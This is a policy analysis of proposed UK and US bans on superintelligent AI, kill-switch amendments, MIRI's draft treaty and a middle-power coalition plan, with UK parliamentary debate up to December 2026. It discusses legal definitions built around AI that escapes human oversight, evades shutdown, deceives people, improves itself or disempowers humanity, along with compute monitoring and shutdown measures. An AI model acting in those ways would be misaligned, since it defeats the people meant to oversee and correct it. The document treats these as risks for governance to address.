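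The precursor rules would restrict DeepMind long before it came close to superintelligence. The act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, when the bill becomes law. Once the home secretary had made the necessary regulations, DeepMind's London staff could no longer let AI systems direct AI research autonomously or train a model to get better at autonomous hacking. Engineers at the London offices of American developers would face the same limits.

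Google could respond by moving the prohibited projects abroad. Under clause 38, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly abroad, and Google already employs many AI researchers in California. Some of the London staff would refuse to go, and the disruption might delay the work by months, but Google would be unlikely to abandon it.

Critics are therefore largely right that a British ban would drive development abroad. A superintelligence built in California would endanger people in London just as much as one built in Britain, so relocating the work would make them hardly any safer. The government would also have less influence in negotiations, because having a leading laboratory in its jurisdiction is one of the few reasons the US and China have to listen to Britain about AI.

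Sobel's case survives this only if other countries follow, and a ban is more persuasive to them when the country passing it has something to lose. A country without an AI industry gives up nothing by forbidding superintelligence, so its ban would not impress other governments. If Britain put its best laboratory at risk, they would have more reason to believe it was serious.

Parliament could limit what Britain loses by passing the ban now and bringing it into force only when the US and several other countries had passed equivalents. Britain would keep DeepMind, other parliaments would still have a text to copy, and ministers could start negotiating straight away. But Britain would have given up nothing, so other governments might take the law as little more than a statement of intent. ControlAI's draft contains no such condition.

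An American ban would be much harder to escape. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the United States, and the US government can restrict exports of the chips that a company would need to start again elsewhere. The serious objection to an American ban is that Chinese developers would catch up during it.

### Ten minutes in September

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets one backbench MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law after question time on most Tuesdays and Wednesdays. An opponent may reply for the same length of time, and the House then decides whether to let the MP bring in the bill. MPs often agree without a vote, and agreeing does not commit them to supporting what the bill says. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) lists four such decisions in the first half of September, on road safety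 plans, superintelligence, digital copies of people's personal data, and student finance.

Sobel presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty in his speech. Superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", he said, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm also reported that ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. It noted that private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

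The next stage is second reading, where MPs debate a bill's principles and can vote on it for the first time. Sobel's bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November. Backbench bills share a small number of Fridays, and those at the top of the day's list tend to use up the time. At 2.30pm a clerk reads out the remaining titles, and a single shout of "Object" stops a bill from going further that day. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows this happening to bills on regulatory impact assessments, abusive lawsuits and ticket sales, one after another. Each received a new date, and two were rescheduled for the following Friday.

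It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill on 13 November. An objection usually blocks a bill in its position without debate, and because the government opposed the ban, a whip would probably have objected if nobody else did. This can happen repeatedly until the parliamentary session ends, when the bill lapses.

Realistically, such a bill serves to put a detailed text on the record and make the government state its position, and both happened within a week. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security when the bill appeared. If ministers do legislate, Sobel's clauses on inspections and emergency orders would be easier to adopt than his ban.

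### The American bill

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, and he and Casar published it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. A system qualifies as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

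The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would have to monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

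The length of the pause would therefore depend on the administration and Congress. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause by quickly writing weak rules. Congress could prolong it for years, perhaps without meaning to, by refusing to fund the department.

Under the American bill, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a common term for forced dissolution. The British bill allows life imprisonment for individuals but is less harsh on companies.

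The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls, and would require the new department to work with the State Department on this. The export controls would give American negotiators leverage that Britain lacks. But Congress can only declare a policy, and presidents conduct the negotiations. That same week, Trump told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

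Several people who build AI endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

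### Would the bans catch today's models?

Lawmakers have also tried to describe superintelligence in legislation other than the two bans. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises. The "kill switch" amendment that Sobel proposed in the UK in 2026 also describes superintelligence.

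| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's ban | Can seriously damage British security by defeating or getting around the state's forces | A ban, with up to life in prison |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Works alone for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains and might modify itself to escape control | Close federal assessment |
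| UK kill-switch amendment | Can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Regular reports to Parliament on the risk |

Hawley and Blumenthal would only assess a system, and only if it had several properties at once, whereas Sanders and Casar would send people to prison over a system with just one.

OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually refers to a stage just short of superintelligence, but Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence requires only that a system match people across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman was right, the bill would already ban Astra, although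 its sponsors had not yet published the text.

OpenAI's lawyers would ask which people the model has to match, because the sponsors' summary doesn't specify. Many AI models can already beat an average person at coding, translation and exams, but fewer can match a specialist in each field. A court that compared models with average people would probably find that all the leading ones were superintelligent.

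Brockman's remark would be irrelevant under Sobel's bill, because a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra could seriously damage British security by defeating the police, the army or the government. Being as clever as a person is not enough for that, so Astra would probably be legal to run.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a harder case. Sobel told the Commons in June that Mythos had shown an unprecedented ability to hack autonomously and that Anthropic had not released it to the public (Hansard, 2026). If a model can break into the networks that ministers and police forces rely on, a prosecutor could argue that it can make them ineffective. Clause 3 does not require a system to do this on its own initiative, although clause 5 does require that of precursor skills. A model that was dangerous only in the hands of a hostile state might therefore count as superintelligence, which the drafters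 presumably did not intend. They could fix this by adding "independently" to clause 3.

The bills also differ in how they treat a model that has a precursor ability but is not superintelligence. Sobel would let Anthropic keep a model that can already hack, but would not let it set out to make one that hacks better in Britain. The American bill is far stricter, as Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 19 November. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify its own functions.

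Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' warning, when they introduced the bill, that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' description it would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Schlangen also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

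Deception is probably the broadest trait on the list, because almost any chatbot can mislead someone. Since the bill forbids possession, it could apply to a student who has downloaded an open-weight model. Prosecutors probably wouldn't pursue such cases, but a law with 20-year sentences should not depend on their restraint.

Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That addresses the fear of a total shutdown but not Schlangen's point about frontier models, which the sponsors may not regard as a problem. They cited the hacking and the automated research as reasons for the bill, and their stated aim is to stop companies from building systems they cannot control. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar said Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". On that view,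 a law that exempted today's frontier models would fail to address the danger.

Banning existing models as well would be a coherent position, but it differs from a ban on superintelligence, which sounds like a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. Voters who support stopping future machines that could overpower humanity have not necessarily agreed to withdraw models that millions of people use at work. Sponsors would do better to argue openly for both, or to exempt existing models as MIRI's draft treaty does.

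The same confusion could damage the treaty. Britain's bill would allow models that America's would make it a crime to possess, so the first two bills that other parliaments could copy already differ on what to ban. Negotiators would have to agree on one line, and they could fail, as they did in the UN talks on cloning.

### A narrower bill for the next Congress

S. 5493 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it, which nobody expects. After the midterm elections in November, Casar began promoting a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he called it a priority for the new Congress and said some Republicans might support it.

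He had a new reason to focus on this. According to Reason magazine, the testing group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that using AI in research and development explained most of the speed-up.

A narrower bill would drop the new department and the disputed comparison with human intelligence, and concentrate on AI self-improvement, the precursor that campaigners fear most. But its drafters would have to define where ordinary help from AI ends and self-improvement begins, and most real cases lie somewhere between a programmer accepting a suggested line of code and an automated laboratory.

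The British draft tests whether a person approved each main stage of the work, which is a usable answer if the drafters also exclude token approval. If Casar's staff adopted this test, ControlAI could fairly claim that a bill with almost no chance of passing in London had become a model for legislation elsewhere.

### Switching off instead of banning

Some lawmakers who find a ban excessive are willing to let ministers shut AI down in an emergency. In March 2026 Sobel and ControlAI proposed this as an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government measure on the security of essential services. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of what became known as new clause 12, which would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems running in them.

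They could use the powers only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important networks, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the company could go to the High Court. Data centres would need the equipment to carry out a shutdown and would have to rehearse it.

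ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition would have little legal effect, since it appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report to Parliament every six months.

Sobel told the Commons on 16 June that he would not press the amendment to a vote, and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. He would almost certainly have lost a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records votes on three other changes that day, and the government defeated one of them by 255 votes to 77.

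Two members of the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron, then revived it. Their version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would also cover AI providers that serve large numbers of people from outside a British data centre. This would close a serious gap, because many of the models Britons use run abroad. Data centre operators and AI providers that failed to prepare for a shutdown would face up to two years in prison, a fine or both. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

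Kidron also proposed a "red lines" clause, which was closer to a prohibition. An AI service covered by the bill could not operate in Britain until the AI Security Institute had confirmed that it was incapable of such things as evading shutdown, dangerously improving itself or conducting sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. The clause would regulate what companies may offer in Britain, not what they may build, so it would give DeepMind less reason to move its researchers.

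Each clause could get into the final text only if ministers supported it or the government was defeated on it. Under the provisional timetable published in August, the Lords would finish with the bill on 2 November, the Commons would consider the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill would return to the Lords on 7 December.

In July 2026, U.S. lawmakers Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Their proposed shutdown power had sponsors from both parties, a political advantage that the Sanders and Casar ban lacked when they introduced it.

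Lawmakers can support a kill switch while expecting superintelligence to arrive. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for Sobel's amendment in June, said there was no point trying to turn back the clock on AI. She wanted safeguards in place for superintelligence, which she thought developers would probably achieve. ControlAI argues that a switch would be useless by then, because a system able to defeat the state could also prevent ministers from turning it off.

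Clause 29 of Sobel's ban would let the home secretary halt work on a system for up to six months at a time if one of its precursor skills was approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no law. New clause 12 would require a breach first. An earlier trigger would make the kill switch more useful against superintelligence, but a minister would have to shut down a profitable system before it had done any visible harm.

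## Could a coalition of willing states begin without the United States and China?

Sobel's bill would have British ministers seek a worldwide ban by approaching four allies, and would let them decide whether to talk to China. MIRI instead wants the United States and China, which lead frontier development, to reach an agreement first and then bring in everyone else. A plan from ControlAI and Conjecture would start with middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead AI development, such as the UK, Canada, Germany and Japan. Scholars dispute which countries qualify, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains.

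### MIRI's draft: Washington and Beijing first

Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China because neither could stop alone for long. They estimate that if the US paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

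Under their draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would run the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, fund the work, appoint the head of a technical body that sets the detailed rules, and amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties. Other states could attend discussions by invitation. The drafters expect that a few other powerful states might gain seats, but they want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

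The consensus rule would protect the limits from industry lobbying, since both powers would have to agree to relax them, but it would make them just as hard to tighten. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either power could therefore let the limits go out of date by withholding consent.

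Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the ban begins.

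Better algorithms would shrink that margin, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest.

Inspectors would have several ways to check compliance:

- They would watch declared data centres with cameras, measure the power they use and rerun samples of their work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one.
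- An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and developers could use only listed techniques.
- The US and China would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.
- Whistleblowers would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum abroad.

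Smaller clusters of hidden hardware are harder to find. The drafters think governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A few researchers pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers would be even harder to catch.

A party that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the US and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The draft gives both the right to run their own verification programmes, using satellites and intelligence agencies, and each would probably trust its own findings most.

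If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a party could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities where it had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. The other parties would have agreed not to retaliate. A country outside the agreement would not have made that promise, so an attack on its data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents. They call force a last resort but think the threat of it is essential to deter anyone who sees superintelligence as a prize.

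In a paper published in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this does not exist. They sketch a gradual path to it, starting with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese leaders that would include a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each year the two governments would then confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that.

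### A milder deal between the same two powers

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, also depends on the US and China but would stop much later. In the scenario, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), inspectors track 98.5% of AI chips, and AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s. When models reach the level of human geniuses in the mid-2030s, the two countries pause to work on controlling them, then deploy millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

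Plan A would therefore permit systems that MIRI, and the Sanders and Casar bill, would forbid. MIRI's draft would also keep dangerous findings secret so that nobody else could use them, while Plan A would publish them so that neither government needed to worry about a hidden breakthrough in the other's laboratories. A commenter on the announcement warned that somebody could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors accepted that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the same document, might be better.

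Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A does not settle how the United States and China would bargain. Sharing research and giving Chinese firms time to catch up would make the deal attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The objection also applies to MIRI's draft, whose drafters concede that it would give up the American lead.

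How much a government values its lead depends on what it thinks will happen to the winner of the race. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued against a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion pursuing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption behind such arguments, that a pause goes against a state's self-interest.

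A simplified calculation shows how this could be. Suppose a government gives itself a three in four chance of winning a race that somebody survives, dreads losing as much as it values winning, and considers extinction ten times worse than losing. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, and winning is worth 1, the expected value of racing is:

(1 − *p*) × (0.75 − 0.25) − 10*p*

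This falls below zero, the value of a joint pause, once *p* exceeds about 5%. So even the favourite should prefer a joint pause if it accepts the 10% estimate MIRI uses. But if the rival races regardless, stopping alone gives up the chance of winning and leaves most of the danger in place, which is why verification matters to MIRI. A leader who puts *p* near zero, as Trump's remarks at the UN suggest he may, has no such reason to stop.

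Waiting for the great powers could take a long time. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Petrovics (2026) describes how cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons has faltered. Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported, and the agreements that limited the largest arsenals have ended without replacements.

### Middle powers first

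The plan from ControlAI and Conjecture follows from their earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that relations between states will depend almost entirely on access to AI. In this model, once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, and its lead can only grow. Middle powers cannot win that race, so they can either ally with a superpower and hope it respects their independence afterwards, or try to stop the race.

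Willing states would form a coalition whose members accept inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft, then use trade to push all other countries to accept them too. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. The coalition's treaty would list forbidden steps in AI research and set a penalty for each. When a non-member took one of these steps, all members would impose the penalty at the same time, so that no single country bore all the retaliation. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves before it succeeded.

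None of this would take effect until the members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so a government could sign early without immediately giving anything up. The economic condition is fairly easy to meet. The European Union, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of world output, but they have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico, which together would bring them to about 20%. A coalition that broad would have a better claim to speak for the world, but few of the added countries supply anything important to AI developers.

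The authors expect membership to grow because each new member adds to the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one superpower could gain by joining and isolating the other, which would then have to join too. The authors acknowledge that this depends on timing, because a government that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at permanent dominance.

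### What middle powers could withhold

MIRI's Technical Governance Team also thinks an agreement can work without every country. In a separate essay, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips and the factories that make them could keep outsiders from large-scale training, but the essay assumes that the coalition includes the US and China. Middle powers control less of the chip supply chain.

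| Country | What it supplies | If it stopped | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips; nobody else makes them | New factories stall, and existing ones suffer without maintenance | ASML's sales, and the American-made parts it needs |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs | Output of new AI chips falls once stocks run out | Its largest export industry and American military protection |
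| Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Output of new AI chips nearly stops | Its main industry, and American help against China |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing | Advanced factories run short | Exports and American military protection |

If the Netherlands and South Korea acted together, a Dutch block on new EUV machines would hardly affect AI developers for a year or more, because chip factories already have machines. Stopping ASML's engineers from maintaining those machines would work faster, but it would also disrupt the production of phones, computers and cars, including those that coalition members buy.

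A ban on supplying high-bandwidth memory would be more precise. MIRI notes that inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large amount of this memory, so the ban would leave most other electronics unaffected. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. A Korean ban would sharply reduce the number of new AI chips within months, although Micron would expand as fast as it could. The ban would harm the industry that earns more than a fifth of South Korea's export income, and the country depends on American troops to deter North Korea.

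An embargo, like PauseAI's plan to lobby chip suppliers, would not shut down existing data centres, most of which are in the US. Chips last several years, so an American company close to superintelligence might reach it with the hardware it already had. The embargo would have to start well before then, when fewer governments would see the need for it.

An embargo on both superpowers would also hurt the US more than China, because the Dutch government has never allowed EUV machines to go to China, and Chinese companies have spent years trying to build their own supply chain. The embargo would therefore narrow the American lead, and Washington would probably see it as help for Beijing.

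Middle powers also have trouble acting together. Chatham House describes ASML's monopoly as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands, but so far the Dutch have mostly used it in line with American policy. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that export controls undermine international control regimes when they target particular states or serve only strategic advantage. A coalition could answer that it would treat all countries alike and lift its controls on any that accepted inspections.

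### Treaties that began without the great powers

The campaign to ban landmines is the best-known case of middle powers moving first. Talks that required consensus failed to produce a ban in 1996, so Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign one by the end of the following year. American negotiators asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty without the US, Russia or China.

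The Mine Ban Treaty did much good. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, legal trade in mines almost ended, and even the United States, which never joined, used hardly any for decades. But clearing mines protects a country's own people whatever its neighbours do, while renouncing superintelligence gives a country almost no protection until every other country does the same.

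The landmine treaty has also weakened where members felt threatened by a country outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, after Russia, which never joined, laid mines across Ukraine. Members of an AI coalition might also leave if an outsider seemed about to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage.

Nuclear campaigners tried both of the approaches that now divide the AI campaigns. In 1997 lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which set out inspections, deadlines and an international agency in detail, much as MIRI's draft does. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. The convention needed the support of the nuclear-armed states, which showed no interest, and two decades later it had not become a treaty.

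ICAN and sympathetic governments eventually backed a much shorter text that states without nuclear weapons could adopt by themselves. It became the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. The treaty strengthened the moral case against the weapons but has not removed any warheads, because its members have none and it gives them no way to put economic pressure on the states that do.

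The Montreal Protocol on CFCs put pressure on non-members. From 1990 its members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Non-members that could show they were following the rules were exempt. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

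The Montreal Protocol is the closest model for the trade measures in the middle-power plan, but the US and the European Community, the main producers of the chemicals it controlled, belonged from the start. The protocol could not enter into force until its members accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. A similar rule for AI would count a coalition's share of the world's AI computing power. The European Union, Japan, the UK and the others that together produce 30% of world output would have a far smaller share of that computing power. American chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell, while AI companies have nothing to sell in place of more capable AI.

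The Montreal Protocol therefore supports MIRI's claim that a coalition that includes the US and China could draw in nearly every other country, but it is less encouraging for a coalition that starts without them. Middle powers could still borrow two of its ideas by exempting any outsider that accepts inspections and paying poorer members' costs. MIRI proposes similar support in its own agreement, through technical help and access to shared computing power for useful applications.

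### Retaliation and lost influence

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks campaigners should give up trying to control American AI from abroad. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he praises the ControlAI and Conjecture plan for honestly describing what a ban without the superpowers would take, but considers it impossible to sell because it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Washington could start to break up the coalition by offering one member cheaper access to AI or threatening it with tariffs.

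Two recent disputes support his view, though both were about much less than the future of AI. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. China has similar power. The Netherlands used emergency powers that September to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Carmakers in Europe began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

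One of the plan's authors has acknowledged that its first version did not deal with pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for any that defect. These would discourage members from leaving, but would also make governments more reluctant to join. The author gave a better answer, which is that members would have to believe in the danger themselves. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy it, or at best to leave it under another state's permanent control, would be hard to bribe. But a coalition needs many governments to hold that belief at once and keep it through changes of leadership.

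Leicht also argues that the attempt itself does damage. Ministers in middle powers listen to advisers who help them with national problems, and a movement that asks them to use their limited influence on a global cause loses their trust. In the US, opponents can dismiss concern about AI as a foreign attempt to regulate American companies. Leicht wants campaigners to help middle powers defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism and cope with job losses. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly advises middle powers to make themselves useful to the US and bargain for access to advanced AI, while building up manufacturing, robotics and other physical industries that AI will need.

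Both alternatives assume that somebody will build superintelligence and that middle powers can still survive and bargain afterwards. Campaigners for a ban reject this because they expect the first superintelligence to kill people in every country. If they are right, Leicht's programme would at best reduce some of the harm before that happens. But the campaigners' coalition would sacrifice trade and alliances for little benefit if the danger is small. Even Leicht thinks countries in the chip supply chain might use their leverage if AI hurt them badly enough, though he calls this economically suicidal.

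Scher and colleagues suggest that middle powers could begin with preparations that provoke no one. They could share the locations of their large data centres, pay for trials of inspection methods that use satellite images, and start tracking AI chips. They could also agree on a single definition of superintelligence, since the British and American bills do not share one. The forum might be the G20, which the UK has been urged to use during its 2027 presidency, or it might grow out of the Paris Call, a declaration that six governments signed in November 2026. These steps would not slow AI development, but they would give Washington and Beijing tested methods and an agreed text if they ever decided to stop.

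### Open models from outside

A coalition could block chips and foreign AI services at its borders, but not open weights published by outsiders. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

The chip limits would not stop people from running it either, because MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. gpt-oss-120B runs on a single H100. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of eight H100s.

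That does not matter much while published models are fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models because they judged in August 2025 that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that if simply running a model could cause catastrophic harm or automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be far more intrusive. An outsider that published a single model of that kind could force members to choose between inspecting much smaller computers and accepting the danger.

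Members could still do something about published models:

- They could forbid companies and cloud providers to use models that broke the coalition's limits. Most businesses would obey, which would reduce the outsider's profits, but criminals would not.
- They could make publishing such a model one of the acts that trigger sanctions, so that developers would have to weigh the cost beforehand.
- They could stop people from using large clusters to improve it, as MIRI's draft would for older models, though not from removing its safeguards.

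A coalition would therefore need to influence developers before they published their models, and without the US and China it would have no direct authority over the companies that release the most capable open models. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US work with China now on common standards for open models that could help someone make a biological weapon. This asks much less than a halt, and both governments have reason to fear such a weapon whatever they think about superintelligence. Middle powers could support the standards by barring their companies from using models that had not passed the agreed tests.

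## How had the British Parliament and government responded by December 2026?

Britain is an obvious candidate to found a coalition of willing states. ControlAI has lobbied lawmakers there for longer than anywhere else, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the country will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027. By December 2026, backbench MPs and peers had repeatedly asked the government to support a ban on superintelligence, and two parliamentary committees had called for binding rules on AI developers. Ministers had not agreed to a ban, though the prime minister had come to share the campaigners' worry that people could lose control of AI.

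### Questions in the Lords, January and February

Peers raised superintelligence four times between early January and 3 February 2026, in two short debates and two questions to ministers.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate with a speech that ControlAI had helped him prepare. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary records, another peer asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power plants. Alex Sobel raised a similar idea in the Commons in March.

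The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Under this approach, the medicines regulator checks AI in healthcare and the financial regulator checks AI in banking, but no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model while a company is building it. A peer interrupted to ask whether that gave the developers a free pass. The minister said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and doubted that one bill could cover everything.

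On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, answered that people still disagreed about its definition and "whether it is achievable", according to Hansard, Parliament's official record. The doubt about definition is reasonable, since the British and American bills that appeared in September define superintelligence quite differently. But ministers could restrict automated AI research or very large training runs without agreeing on a definition. Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable is a good reason to wait only if the government would still have time to act once that became clear.

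Baroness Harding, a Conservative, cited a British precedent for acting early. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of research on human embryos. Warnock proposed a limit of 14 days on such experiments, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about two days. The rule lasted for 40 years. Harding wanted a similar commission on superintelligence because she worried that the AI Security Institute studies what AI does and not what it should do. Lloyd praised the institute's research in reply. Neither mentioned a weakness in the comparison, which is that nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence as simply as an inspector can count 14 days.

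Three days later Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium. Ten peers, including Hunt, spoke before the minister. Five supported a moratorium or a ban, among them Arlene Foster and the Bishop of Hereford, and five thought it wrong or unworkable, at least for now. As Hansard (2026) records, Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but saw no chance of one in the short term because she expected President Trump to block it. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He suggested a consultation on legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing.

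Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. He pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread even though they require enriched uranium and conspicuous facilities, and thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide. His first objection applies to Britain stopping alone, which Hunt had not proposed. For now, he is probably wrong about how easy superintelligence would be to hide, since governments can find the large data centres that frontier training needs, though better algorithms could change that.

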